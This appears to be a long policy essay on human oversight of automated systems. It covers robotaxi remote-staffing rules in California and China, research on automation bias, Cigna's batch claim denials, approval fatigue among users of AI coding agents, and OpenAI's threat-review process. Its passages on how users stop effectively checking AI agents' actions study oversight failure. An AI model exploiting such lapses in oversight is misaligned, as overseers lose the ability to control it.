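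The workload depends even more on how often the cars send requests. Waymo's cars provided over 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 rides for each hour that an agent was on duty. Suppose each request takes an agent 30 seconds. If one ride in ten produced a request, an agent would be busy for less than two minutes an hour, leaving plenty of agents to spare. With the same ratio of agents to cars, three requests per ride would keep an agent busy for 51 minutes an hour, leaving almost nobody free to help in a blackout.

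In December 2023, China's transport ministry issued trial guidelines that let fully autonomous taxis run without a safety operator on board if the city government agreed and the cars stayed in a designated area. The guidelines set a much stricter ratio, requiring at least one remote safety operator for every three cars, according to *自动驾驶出租汽车示范应用远程安全员操作规范编制说明* (2025), a document from the ministry's research academy, 交通运输部科学研究院. Taxis with less advanced automation needed a safety operator on board. CSET, a Georgetown research centre, had not seen a final version of the guidelines when it published its translation, *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles*.

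The Chinese and Waymo figures describe different jobs, so they do not show that China demanded fourteen times as much supervision as Waymo provides. The research academy was drafting an operating standard under which remote operators would watch the car and its surroundings during normal driving, and take over or pull the car over if something went wrong. A person can do this live monitoring for only a few cars at a time, while an agent who answers brief questions from a pool can serve many more.

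Research has mostly not settled how many vehicles one person should supervise. The Senate committee found studies that recommended ratios from one person for two vehicles to one for twelve. Bogg and Birrell, whose study was the most influential in California, tested how many simulated vehicles one person can supervise. According to the Assembly Committee on Transportation, supervisors did best with five to seven vehicles and could manage a temporary surge to nine before they began to miss necessary interventions. With only three, they tended to mistake normal driving for faults and take over unnecessarily.

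Those results pose a problem for both sides. They suggest that one person for three cars, the ratio in China's guidelines and in the first version of Cortese's bill, could produce worse supervision than one for five, and that nobody could properly watch 43 cars. But Bogg and Birrell studied people watching vehicles, which Waymo's agents don't do, so the study can't establish whether Waymo has too few agents for the work it gives them.

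### What the companies told Senator Markey

On 3 February 2026 Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his office, sets out what they disclosed. Only Waymo had remote staff overseas, and those staff hold Philippine driving licences instead of American ones. The average one-way delay in sending information between a car and a remote worker ranged from about 100 milliseconds to at least 300. Waymo's was 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad.

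Markey's report treats the longer delay as a safety risk. Waymo replies that its agents only give advice while the car drives itself, so a tenth of a second matters far less than it would to someone steering by video. Waymo is probably right about ordinary requests, but as the report notes, nobody has established how much delay makes remote advice dangerous.

The companies' practices give mixed support to the claim that competition cuts staffing. Waymo, which has by far the largest robotaxi fleet in California, has moved about half of its remote workforce to a country with lower wages. The other six kept all of theirs in the United States, though several run small operations and might look for savings as they grow. None of this shows that any company has fewer people than it needs.

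Markey also asked how often remote staff intervene and in what share of cases their input changes the car's plan. All seven companies refused to say. Aurora wrote that the frequency varies. May Mobility argued that companies don't measure it in a standard way, so publishing the numbers could mislead people. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and withheld its ratio of operators to vehicles on similar grounds, although it published the two numbers needed to estimate that ratio.

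Waymo also argues in its letter that the raw number of requests exaggerates how much the cars depend on people, because the cars resolve most requests themselves. This is a fair objection to publishing that number alone, but it doesn't apply to the second figure Markey asked for, the share of requests in which a person changed what the car did.

Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. The software has evidently improved at handling these obstacles, but the total number of remote interactions may not have fallen. Staff might spend as much time helping vehicles as before, but on other problems.

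Every company assured Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but a case investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that examines transport accidents, casts doubt on this. A Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. In his report, Markey asks whether the worker held an American licence and whether the delay had left the worker with an outdated picture, but he doesn't answer either question.

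A remote worker was available when the car needed help, so the staffing was sufficient in the narrow sense, but the worker's mistake seems to have made things worse. This is one incident among millions of rides, and remote workers may have prevented many others that nobody recorded. Still, a rule setting a minimum number of supervisors would also need standards for their training and for the information on their screens. Otherwise, a company could comply by adding people who respond faster but give bad advice.

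### How California dropped its ratio

The March 2026 version of Cortese's bill would have required at least one remote assistant or remote driver for every three robotaxis at all times. With all 3,000 of its cars running, Waymo would have needed 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. The bill would also have required remote staff to live in the United States and hold a California driving licence, and companies to get a technician to the scene of an accident within ten minutes.

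The Senate's appropriations committee loosened the ratio to one for five in May, as the California Legislature's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* records. The new ratio matched the lower end of Bogg and Birrell's range and would have cut Waymo's requirement to 600. The Senate passed the bill in this form by 27 votes to 9.

In June the staff of the Assembly's transportation committee recommended removing the ratio. They read the research as showing that a person could safely handle more than five vehicles. They thought it unreasonable to set a legal ratio based on today's vehicles, because the technology will improve. They considered a $5,000 penalty for missing the ratio too heavy for a new industry. They also wanted to see first whether companies complied with a new rule on answering emergency calls. The ratio had been removed by the committee hearing of 1 July, and the Assembly Committee on Communications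 and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) describes a general duty to respond in its place.

The committee's first reason is weaker than the others. Bogg and Birrell found that performance held steady up to about nine vehicles, which would justify a limit of seven or nine but doesn't support one of forty. A better argument would have been that Waymo's agents do a different job from the people in the study. The committee's point about improving technology is stronger, though a legislature could have addressed it by letting the regulator revise the number every year or two.

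Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and its provisions take effect on 1 July 2028. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), requires a company to ensure "through its staffing and assignments" that remote workers can immediately respond to any request for support, but it sets no ratio. The company must also have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions that it identifies in its own planning. It must immediately dispatch a technician if a car is stuck or blocking traffic, or if emergency officials ask for help.

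The law therefore makes staffing grow with use, but it ties the growth to requests for help instead of the number of cars. A company whose cars need half as much help can employ roughly half as many people. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must set guidelines on reasonable response times for technicians, taking into account the size and concentration of the fleet and the company's capacity to handle several incidents at once. The San Francisco blackout would be an obvious test for those guidelines.

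The duty has some gaps. The company estimates its own peak demand and has a reason to estimate low. It also need not respond immediately if a wider telecommunications failure cuts off its cars, so a power cut that disabled mobile masts could suspend the duty in the kind of emergency that prompted the bill. The requirement that remote workers live in the United States and hold a suitable licence now covers only remote drivers, so Waymo can keep its assistants in the Philippines.

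Enforcement is uneven too. Cities can seek up to $5,000 each time a company fails to dispatch a technician, and up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs an emergency for more than 30 minutes after officials request a technician. These penalties do not cover the duty to have enough remote staff. A company must certify that it meets that duty before the DMV will renew its permit or let it expand. Being refused either is a serious threat to a growing business, but the check relies heavily on the company's own word.

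### Thirty seconds to answer the telephone

The rule that the Assembly committee wanted to try first comes from a 2024 law, AB 1777, and took effect on 1 July 2026. Companies with driverless cars must staff a telephone line for emergency officials so that a person answers within 30 seconds. Officials must be able to reach a person just as quickly through a voice device in the car. That person must have what the law calls situational awareness of the cars and be able to immobilise a car, move it as the official directs or let the official move it.

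This rule addresses the 53-minute hold directly, and an inspector can check it with a stopwatch. The company can still choose how many people to employ, but those people have to be available when calls come in. Under rules it adopted in April 2026, the DMV can respond to violations by limiting a company's fleet, hours or area of operation. Previously, it could only suspend or revoke the permit.

However, answering calls quickly doesn't ensure that stopped cars get moved. During the blackout, San Francisco's dispatchers made 31 calls, while Waymo's cars made 1,593 long stops. A small team could have answered every call on time and still lacked the people to free the cars. The telephone rule works best with a duty to resolve the problem, which SB 1246 partly creates through its requirements on remote staff and technicians.

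Companies can also maintain the ratio of staff to machines by withdrawing machines. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and will make fewer cars available if they are overloaded. A staffing minimum that rises with use would make this practice a legal obligation. A chatbot company might have to pause new sign-ups or switch off a risky feature until it had enough reviewers, which would give it a strong reason to hire in advance.

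### Whether a ratio punishes better systems

The industry's main reply is that a fixed ratio ignores how much help a system needs. One company's 1,000 cars might each need a person once an hour, while another company's 1,000 cars each need one once a month. At one person for every five cars, both companies must employ 200 people on every shift, so the company with the better software gets no reward for it. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* makes this objection, criticising the ratio as disconnected from measures such as requests for assistance per hour, trip or mile. Waymo reports that its cars make materially fewer requests per mile than they used to, and expects its staffing to change accordingly.

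Waymo also reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers in the same areas. If this is right, a rule that slowed the spread of such cars by making them more expensive could lead to more deaths. But Cortese and the firefighters were worried about stationary cars holding up ambulances. Crash figures don't measure that, and a fleet that rarely crashes may still have too few people to clear a junction.

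The objection to a fixed ratio is sound in principle, but only the rate at which people intervene could show which fleets need less help, and all seven companies withheld that rate from Markey. If the industry wants regulators to judge it by requests per mile, it has to show them those figures. Companies could protect trade secrets by giving the figures to a regulator in confidence, and the regulator could define the measures to address May Mobility's worry that they are inconsistent.

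A legislature could require one person for every five cars by default, and allow a company fewer people if it proves to the regulator that its cars rarely need help and that its staff could cope with a citywide failure. Companies with good software would then have a reason to disclose how often their cars need help.

California gave up this leverage in the final version of SB 1246. Earlier versions would have made companies keep staffing records and publish monthly counts of incidents in which remote staff took control or a car needed manual control. The final law requires quarterly data on technicians' response times and on how companies handle emergencies and blocked roads, but not on staffing or how often remote assistants intervene. The DMV separately collects reports of stopped cars and system failures, which will reveal some of the worst cases, but neither set of data will show whether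 70 people are enough for 3,000 cars.

### Applying the argument to chatbots

A minimum staffing ratio would be harder to justify for chatbots than for cars. Regulators can at least count the cars in operation. One chatbot user may ask for a recipe once a month while another talks about suicide every night, so a ratio of reviewers to users would be an even worse measure of workload than a ratio of agents to cars.

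A duty to respond to requests, like the one California adopted, would transfer more easily in some situations, such as when police need to reach a chatbot company about a threat or a user asks for a human being. The company could reasonably be required to answer within a set time and to employ enough people to do so. The required staff would grow with use, and nobody would have to read ordinary conversations.

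But it would miss people who never ask for help. A robotaxi sends a request when its software is uncertain, and if it blocks a street, somebody will call. Nobody called OpenAI about Van Rootselaar's conversations. Its staff read them anyway, and management decided not to alert the police. Requiring a minimum number of reviewers would not have changed that decision.

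## The case that human reviewers give false assurance

A minimum number of human reviewers helps only if the reviewers catch mistakes. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that they often can't, and that requiring them anyway makes bad systems easier to adopt. Green was writing about software that governments use to help make decisions about people, but the argument applies equally to a company that responds to concerns about its chatbot by pointing to its reviewers.

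### What 41 policies ask of people

Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. They take three main approaches. Some forbid decisions made by software alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does for decisions with serious effects. Others treat the output as advice and leave the final decision to an official. The strictest require "meaningful" involvement, meaning the official must understand the output and be able to override it.

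All of these policies assume that the official will notice when the software is wrong. Green's first objection is that the evidence suggests officials tend to defer to faulty output and, when they do overrule the software, often pick the wrong cases. Warnings don't seem to help much. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing if it came with cautions about its limits. Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača later tested this approach in an experiment and found limited effects, as Crootof, Kaminski and Price note in *Humans in the Loop* (2023).

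It is also odd for an agency to buy software because it expects the software to make better decisions than its staff, and then ask the same staff to spot the bad ones. This is less of a problem if the reviewer can get information the software wasn't given. A benefits officer can phone the claimant, for example, but someone reading a flagged chat may have little beyond the text that a classifier has already scored.

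Green therefore also objects that requiring human oversight creates a false sense of security. If officials can't correct a faulty algorithm, requiring them to review its decisions leaves the fault in place. An agency can buy a controversial tool and answer critics by pointing to the official who signs each decision, without ever defending its choice to use the tool. If the tool then harms people, the agency and the vendor can both blame the official.

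This second objection depends on the evidence about reviewers, because the assurance would be justified if they caught most serious errors. It also depends on what agencies would have done if they couldn't point to a reviewer. Some might have dropped the tool, but others might have used it with nobody checking.

### Adding a person without saying why

The American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price say they generally disagree about whether people or software should make decisions, but they agree that lawmakers add people to automated systems carelessly. They call the mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for software's rigidity and assume the combination will have the strengths of both. The person may instead slow the software down without improving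 its decisions, or the software may produce cases too fast for anyone to use judgement on them.

Crootof and colleagues list nine purposes that a person might serve in an automated system. The most obvious is to correct errors. A person may also take over when the system breaks down, give reasons for a decision, respect the dignity of the people it affects, or take responsibility for it. Some people are there to slow the process down or to help the public deal with the system. Others are there mainly to preserve a job or to show that somebody has done something.

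Laws rarely specify which of these purposes human reviewers should serve, and the purposes require different people. Someone who explains decisions needs time with each applicant, while someone who handles breakdowns may have nothing to do for weeks. If a law doesn't name the purpose, a regulator can't tell whether the reviewers are achieving it.

### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that people who work with automated systems can take the blame when those systems fail, even if they had little control over them. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

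One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that directly measured the water level in the reactor. The operators inferred from other readings that there was too much water, so they shut off the pumps that were still cooling the reactor. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe that started the accident. The presidential commission recognised these wider failures, but still wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

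Crootof and colleagues also cite the destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with another vessel in 2017 after its crew lost track of which station was steering. Ten sailors died in the collision. The on-screen indicator of who had control was too small for the helmsmen to notice. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same navigation system on its destroyers.

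Scholars picked these accidents because they fit the argument, so the cases can't show how often blame is misplaced. Some of the people involved also deserved part of the blame. Elish opens with the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a programme on a phone, and that Uber had supervised its drivers badly and done little to keep them attentive. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

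The same thing could easily happen to a chatbot reviewer. Suppose a reviewer has 15 seconds for each flagged conversation and dismisses one whose author later kills someone. The company's log will show who dismissed the flag and when, but probably not who set the 15-second target. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) finds that such failures are often outside the person's control, and says British and EU law should assign responsibility in a way that avoids this kind of scapegoating.

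### People and software against the better of the two

The most thorough test of Green's first objection is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did a task alone, how well an AI system did it alone, and how well they did it together.

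On average, people and AI systems working together performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. An organisation that cared only about performance would therefore have done better, on average, using only the better of the two.

The average combines two opposite results. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI did better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI's own. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, which is also how most human review works.

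One set of experiments in the sample used the same design for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI, and that others overrule it when it is right.

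A chatbot company therefore needs to know whether its reviewers, working alone, would judge a flagged chat better than its classifier does. It could find out by testing both on the same set of past cases with known outcomes. If the classifier were more accurate, letting a reviewer make the final decision might well lead to worse decisions.

Newer AI has not removed the problem. The same researchers now run a version of the study in which AI agents find the papers and extract the results (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). By October 2026 it covered 420 papers, all on generative AI and nearly all new to the analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 comparisons, because most experiments didn't test AI alone. The researchers checked the agents' work on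 only 30 papers at each stage.

Combinations of people and software did better in the new data when each handled different parts of the task. This is a correlation across very different experiments, so other differences between them may explain it. Still, it counts against the usual arrangement, in which a person repeats a decision the software has already made.

Most of these experiments also weight all errors equally, which a regulator wouldn't. A reviewer who wrongly overrules the software in 50 trivial cases but stops one killing lowers the average accuracy, yet is clearly worth having. Green's objection needs evidence about serious errors specifically, which the pooled averages don't provide.

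### Forty clinicians and 200 knee scans

An experiment on diagnosing knee injuries comes closer, because it recorded what people did each time the AI was wrong. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals looked at the same 200 MRI scans twice, at least two weeks apart, to decide whether a ligament had ruptured. They saw an AI system's diagnosis in only one round, and the order of the rounds was random.

People reading the scans were right 87.2% of the time without the AI and 96.4% of the time with it. Using the AI also cut their time per scan from 14 seconds to about 9. The AI alone was right on about 91% of the scans, so people using the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone.

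When the AI was wrong, the clinicians still gave the right answer about two-thirds of the time. But they had been right on 77% of the same cases when they worked without the AI, so its mistakes made them less accurate. In 132 of the 8,000 readings, a clinician who was right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing its wrong diagnosis. These readings made up 45.5% of all the mistakes that remained.

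The researchers later interviewed 20 of the clinicians, and all of them denied that the AI had misled them. If a regulator asks reviewers whether they think for themselves, they will presumably say that they do.

The result also complicates the pattern in the meta-analysis. The 15 clinicians without sports-medicine training were right 79% of the time alone, well below the AI, but reached 95.5% with its help. People can improve on software that is more accurate than they are, provided they make different mistakes and have some idea when to trust it. The researchers helped with this by showing the clinicians examples of the AI's errors before the test and telling them not to rely on it completely. Each diagnosis also came with a confidence level.

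### When the advice is wrong

Reviewers did much worse in other medical experiments. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

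*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes this as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in medicine, but warns against applying the figures directly to practice. The AI was simulated, and a product that was wrong in 12 cases out of 40 would be unlikely to stay in clinical use. Ratings on a scale are also easier to sway than a yes-or-no finding, because choosing between neighbouring grades is partly a matter of judgement.

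AI can also mislead radiologists by missing a cancer. In a study published in the journal Radiology, readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had overlooked the cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that they looked at those images less. Similarly, a low risk score shown next to a conversation may discourage a company's reviewers from reading it closely.

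Jabbour and colleagues tested a popular remedy, giving reviewers explanations of the AI's output. Hospital clinicians diagnosed written cases with the help of AI models, some of which the researchers had deliberately biased. The biased models cut the clinicians' accuracy from a baseline of 73% to 61.7%. When clinicians also saw an explanation of what the model had looked at, their accuracy was 63.9%, not a statistically significant improvement. The researchers concluded that clinicians may be unable to act as a failsafe against flawed AI, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

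All of these tests contained far more errors than a reviewer at a large company would see, and people are more likely to miss things that are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything learn to say "nothing here" quickly. In later experiments with simple images, much of the effect disappeared when people could correct a hasty answer, so the miss rate depends on the design of the task as well as the limits of attention.

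A company can flag more selectively so that serious cases make up a larger share of the queue, but it will then miss more of them.

### A hundred hours at Cigna

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, often denied claims without looking at the case, unlike volunteers in laboratory studies. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's PxDx system compared the test or procedure on a bill with the patient's diagnosis and picked out mismatches, and doctors then signed the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor said submitting 50 denials took about ten seconds.

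According to internal company documents that the reporters obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The average is the total time divided by the number of claims, so the doctors didn't necessarily look at each file. If the batch account is right, they opened hardly any of them.

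Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool for common, inexpensive procedures, did not use AI, and helped doctors get paid faster. It also pointed out that the checks came after treatment, so nobody went without care because of them. These are fair points about how much harm the system did, but they don't refute the charge that the doctor's review was nominal, and a patient who receives an unexpected bill is still worse off.

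Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed parts of the case and let others continue. Under the patients' insurance plans, a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and the judge found it plausible that signing in bulk broke this term. At that stage a court assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish how long anyone spent on a claim.

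Cigna's case is the clearest example of what Green describes. The law required a doctor's involvement, and a doctor's signature made an automated denial look like a medical judgement. The case is worse than chatbot supervision in one respect, because an insurer saves money on each denial that stands, while a chatbot company usually gains little from a wrong decision on a flagged threat except the reviewer's time it saves.

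Michigan's unemployment agency, by contrast, let a system called MIDAS make some fraud findings with no human reviewer. The system sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that people often didn't check, charged those who failed to answer with fraud, and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of the fully automated findings to be wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed.

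The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so the gap isn't a reliable measure of the reviewers' effect. The reviewers probably did stop many false accusations, but an agency could still truthfully promise human review and be wrong about nearly half the people it accused.

### Users who supervise their own agents

Users now supervise AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending emails or changing files. A typical agent needs the user's permission before taking certain steps. This is prior approval, but the approver is a customer who has no training for the role and bought the product to save effort.

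*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that requiring users to approve an agent's actions weakens their ability to review them. Users have to follow a long stream of plans and actions, produced faster than anyone can read, while also thinking about the original task. After many harmless requests, they stop paying close attention to what they approve, which the paper calls "approval fatigue". Experienced programmers also take shortcuts, with some treating the agent's stated plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes automated tests.

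The longer-term worry dates to 1983, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation takes away the practice operators need to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop, in which companies train new models on the responses of users who weren't really checking, so careless approvals reinforce the approved conduct in the next agent. Theirs is a position paper that collects other people's findings, and some of its evidence is self-reported.

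The best figures on approval come from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, asks users before it runs commands or edits files. In March 2026 the company reported that users approved 93% of these requests. This figure doesn't measure how often they approved without checking, which is much harder to find out. Most requests may have deserved approval, in which case a careful user would also have approved most of them. But a user who approves more than nine requests in ten is, like Wolfe's volunteers, looking for something that is rarely there.

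Many users stop approving individual steps. Anthropic had reported a month earlier that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from prior approval to live monitoring, and may be supervising better than the approval figures suggest. Most of these users were working on code, which they could test and usually undo. Someone whose agent pays bills or answers the family's email is less able to test or undo what it does.

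Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies including deliberate pauses at important steps, training in the signs of fatigue, and rotating overseers so that their attention recovers. An employer can do all of this for its staff, but a private user has nobody to rotate with. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so the duty to appoint trained and competent overseers doesn't protect them.

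Approval requests also shift blame from the company to the user. If an agent asks for approval forty times a day and the thirty-eighth request is for a payment to a fraudster, the user will be on record as having agreed, even though the company chose how often to ask, what to display and which steps to bundle together. Elish's argument applies more strongly here than to a paid reviewer, because the user bears the loss as well as the blame.

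### Whether better conditions would help

Defenders of human review reply that most of this evidence shows people working under conditions in which anyone would fail. *Beyond Automation*, a paper on medical responsibility, argues that clinicians need time and independence to challenge a system, as well as the knowledge and power that Sterz and colleagues require. Cigna's doctors lacked the time. Green partly agrees. Commenting on Google's automated bans of Gmail accounts, he pointed out that the overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

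Some evidence supports the defenders. *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI that preselects job applicants, found that people who verified the AI's output more thoroughly made better decisions, and that both the software's design and the organisation around it mattered. The knee researchers estimated that hiding the AI's diagnosis in the range where it misled people more often than it helped would cut automation bias by 41.7%, but this came from a simulation using their existing data.

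The evidence for most other remedies is thin. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, which maps earlier reviews of the subject, found that those reviews generally recommend remedies such as training and transparency without assessing whether they work. Experiments have tested some remedies, including interfaces that make people think before they see the AI's answer. But a regulator who orders "training against automation bias" can't yet know how much it will improve safety.

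The larger difficulty is volume. A reviewer who needs five minutes for a conversation instead of 15 seconds costs twenty times as much per case. A hospital can perhaps afford this because it has a limited number of patients. A company with hundreds of millions of users can afford it only for a small fraction of conversations, so giving reviewers good working conditions depends on software that correctly picks which conversations they review.

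### Someone to answer for the decision

The other reply is that accuracy isn't the only reason to have a human reviewer. Someone who loses an account or receives a visit from the police may want a person to explain why, listen to their side and answer for the decision. Crootof and colleagues include all of these among their nine purposes, and none of them requires the reviewer to be more accurate than the software.

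The public seems to care whether humans are involved in decisions, though perhaps less than one might expect. Crootof and colleagues cite an experiment in which people considered a decision less legitimate as AI's role in it grew, but the source of the data affected their view far more than whether a person or a machine decided. A company that judged customers by their private chats might therefore gain little trust by adding a human reviewer.

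Accountability may also improve accuracy. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that people who feel accountable for their own decisions are less prone to automation bias. If so, removing all responsibility from reviewers would be a mistake, even though Elish is right that they often carry too much.

The two views are compatible if people are responsible for what they control. A reviewer can fairly be held responsible for ignoring an explicit threat they had time to read. The manager who set the reading time should answer for threats that reviewers didn't have time to read properly, and anyone who overrules a reviewer's advice to call the police should answer for that decision. A law that holds only the reviewer responsible will miss the people with the most power over the result.

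### Proof before use

Green's argument holds only in a narrower form than the paper's title suggests. People can sometimes oversee an AI system, since the knee clinicians, the bird-watchers and probably the Michigan reviewers all improved on software alone. But a reviewer's presence or signature isn't evidence of protection, and reviewers are poor judges of their own work. The same policy can result in 96% accuracy or in a denial made in 1.2 seconds. Anyone who relies on human review should therefore have to show that it works for the task in question.

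Green proposes roughly this, and calls it institutional oversight. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one and give empirical evidence that its planned human oversight works. It would then have to submit this justification for public, democratic review and get approval before adopting the system. Because the agency is responsible for showing that oversight works, an official's failure to catch errors would be a sign that the agency's evidence was wrong.

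A company could produce the evidence in practice. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from the AI company Scale AI for testing an agent together with its human reviewers. The company using the method sets a reliability target, compares rules for sending cases to a person, and chooses the cheapest rule that meets the target. It then checks that rule on cases it has not used before.

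In a test of 16 AI systems on 750 medical audits, two systems had nearly the same accuracy without human review, 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, the more accurate system needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, while the other needed 29.6%. This was apparently because the more accurate system's confidence was a worse guide to which answers needed checking. A regulator who set the number of reviewers by accuracy would have assigned fewer to the system that needed more.

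The method takes a model of the human reviewer as an input. If the modeled reviewer reads carefully, an arrangement that fails with tired reviewers will still pass the test. The company would have to measure how its actual reviewers perform at their usual pace, and do so again when the software or the workload changed.

Green's requirement of public approval is harder to apply to a general chatbot. A city council can debate whether its police should use a particular tool for a particular purpose, but a chatbot of this kind has no single purpose, serves people in many countries, and may run on a new model within months of any vote. A regulator could decide instead, but it would have to judge evidence that the company collected about a system it understands much better than the regulator does. Unless outsiders can check that evidence, institutional oversight could give the same false assurance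 as a human reviewer's approval.

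## The case for automated monitoring with people reviewing what it flags

Companies that run chatbots and social networks mostly want software to monitor activity and people to handle the cases it flags. OpenAI, TikTok and Meta all work roughly this way. Regulators have some reason to be suspicious of this arrangement because it is cheap, but it may be the only way to check everything on a very large system. How well it protects people depends on whether the software finds the serious cases and whether the company then acts on them.

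### What the companies argue

More than 900 million people use ChatGPT, according to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*. If each had one conversation a day and reviewers spent five minutes on each conversation, OpenAI would need nearly 11 million reviewers working seven-hour shifts to read them all. Software can scan every conversation as it happens. The companies conclude they should save people for work that needs judgement, such as deciding flagged cases, hearing appeals and checking the quality of the software's decisions.

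Supporters' best example is child sexual abuse material. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for such material in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. A standard tool for this work is hash-matching, in which software compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. A match needs little interpretation, and staff browsing chats would never find as many. The total doesn't measure how many reports helped the police or how much material OpenAI missed, but it shows that software can search at a scale that people can't.

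Software also spares people some very unpleasant work. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health.

Threats of violence are harder for software to judge than abuse images, which are illegal whoever sends them. A description of a school shooting could come from a novelist or from someone planning one. OpenAI gives this as its reason for having people review what the software flags.

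### From a flag to the police

In April 2026, OpenAI described how it handles violent threats. A reviewer reads the flagged messages in context, and if the reviewer finds a serious enough violation, OpenAI aims to close the account immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to prevent new ones. The user can appeal, and most cases go no further than this.

A limited number of cases go to a deeper investigation, where staff use structured criteria to assess the overall risk. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI's test for calling the police is whether there is an imminent and credible risk to other people. A user can meet this test without having named a target, a method or a time. If a parent has linked their account to a teenager's, OpenAI may also alert the parent when its software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress.

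Each of these steps filters out false alarms, but at each one someone may also dismiss a real threat. Suppose reviewers forward 90% of the real threats they see, investigators forward 90% of those, and whoever makes the final decision approves 90% of what remains. About 27% of the real threats the software found would never reach the police. OpenAI's description of the process doesn't include an error rate for any step, the number of reviewers, or a time limit for reviews.

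OpenAI has since given the software more power to act by itself. Under safeguards it announced on 30 October 2026, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. Ending a chat automatically is much faster than waiting for a reviewer, but it stops only the conversation, so a person still has to decide whether the user is dangerous.

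### More than 200 referrals in three months

In the same announcement, OpenAI disclosed that it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace it would make more than 800 a year, over 25 times the 15 to 30 a year that Mint reports for the period before the shooting. The increase is large enough to suggest that OpenAI has changed how it handles threats.

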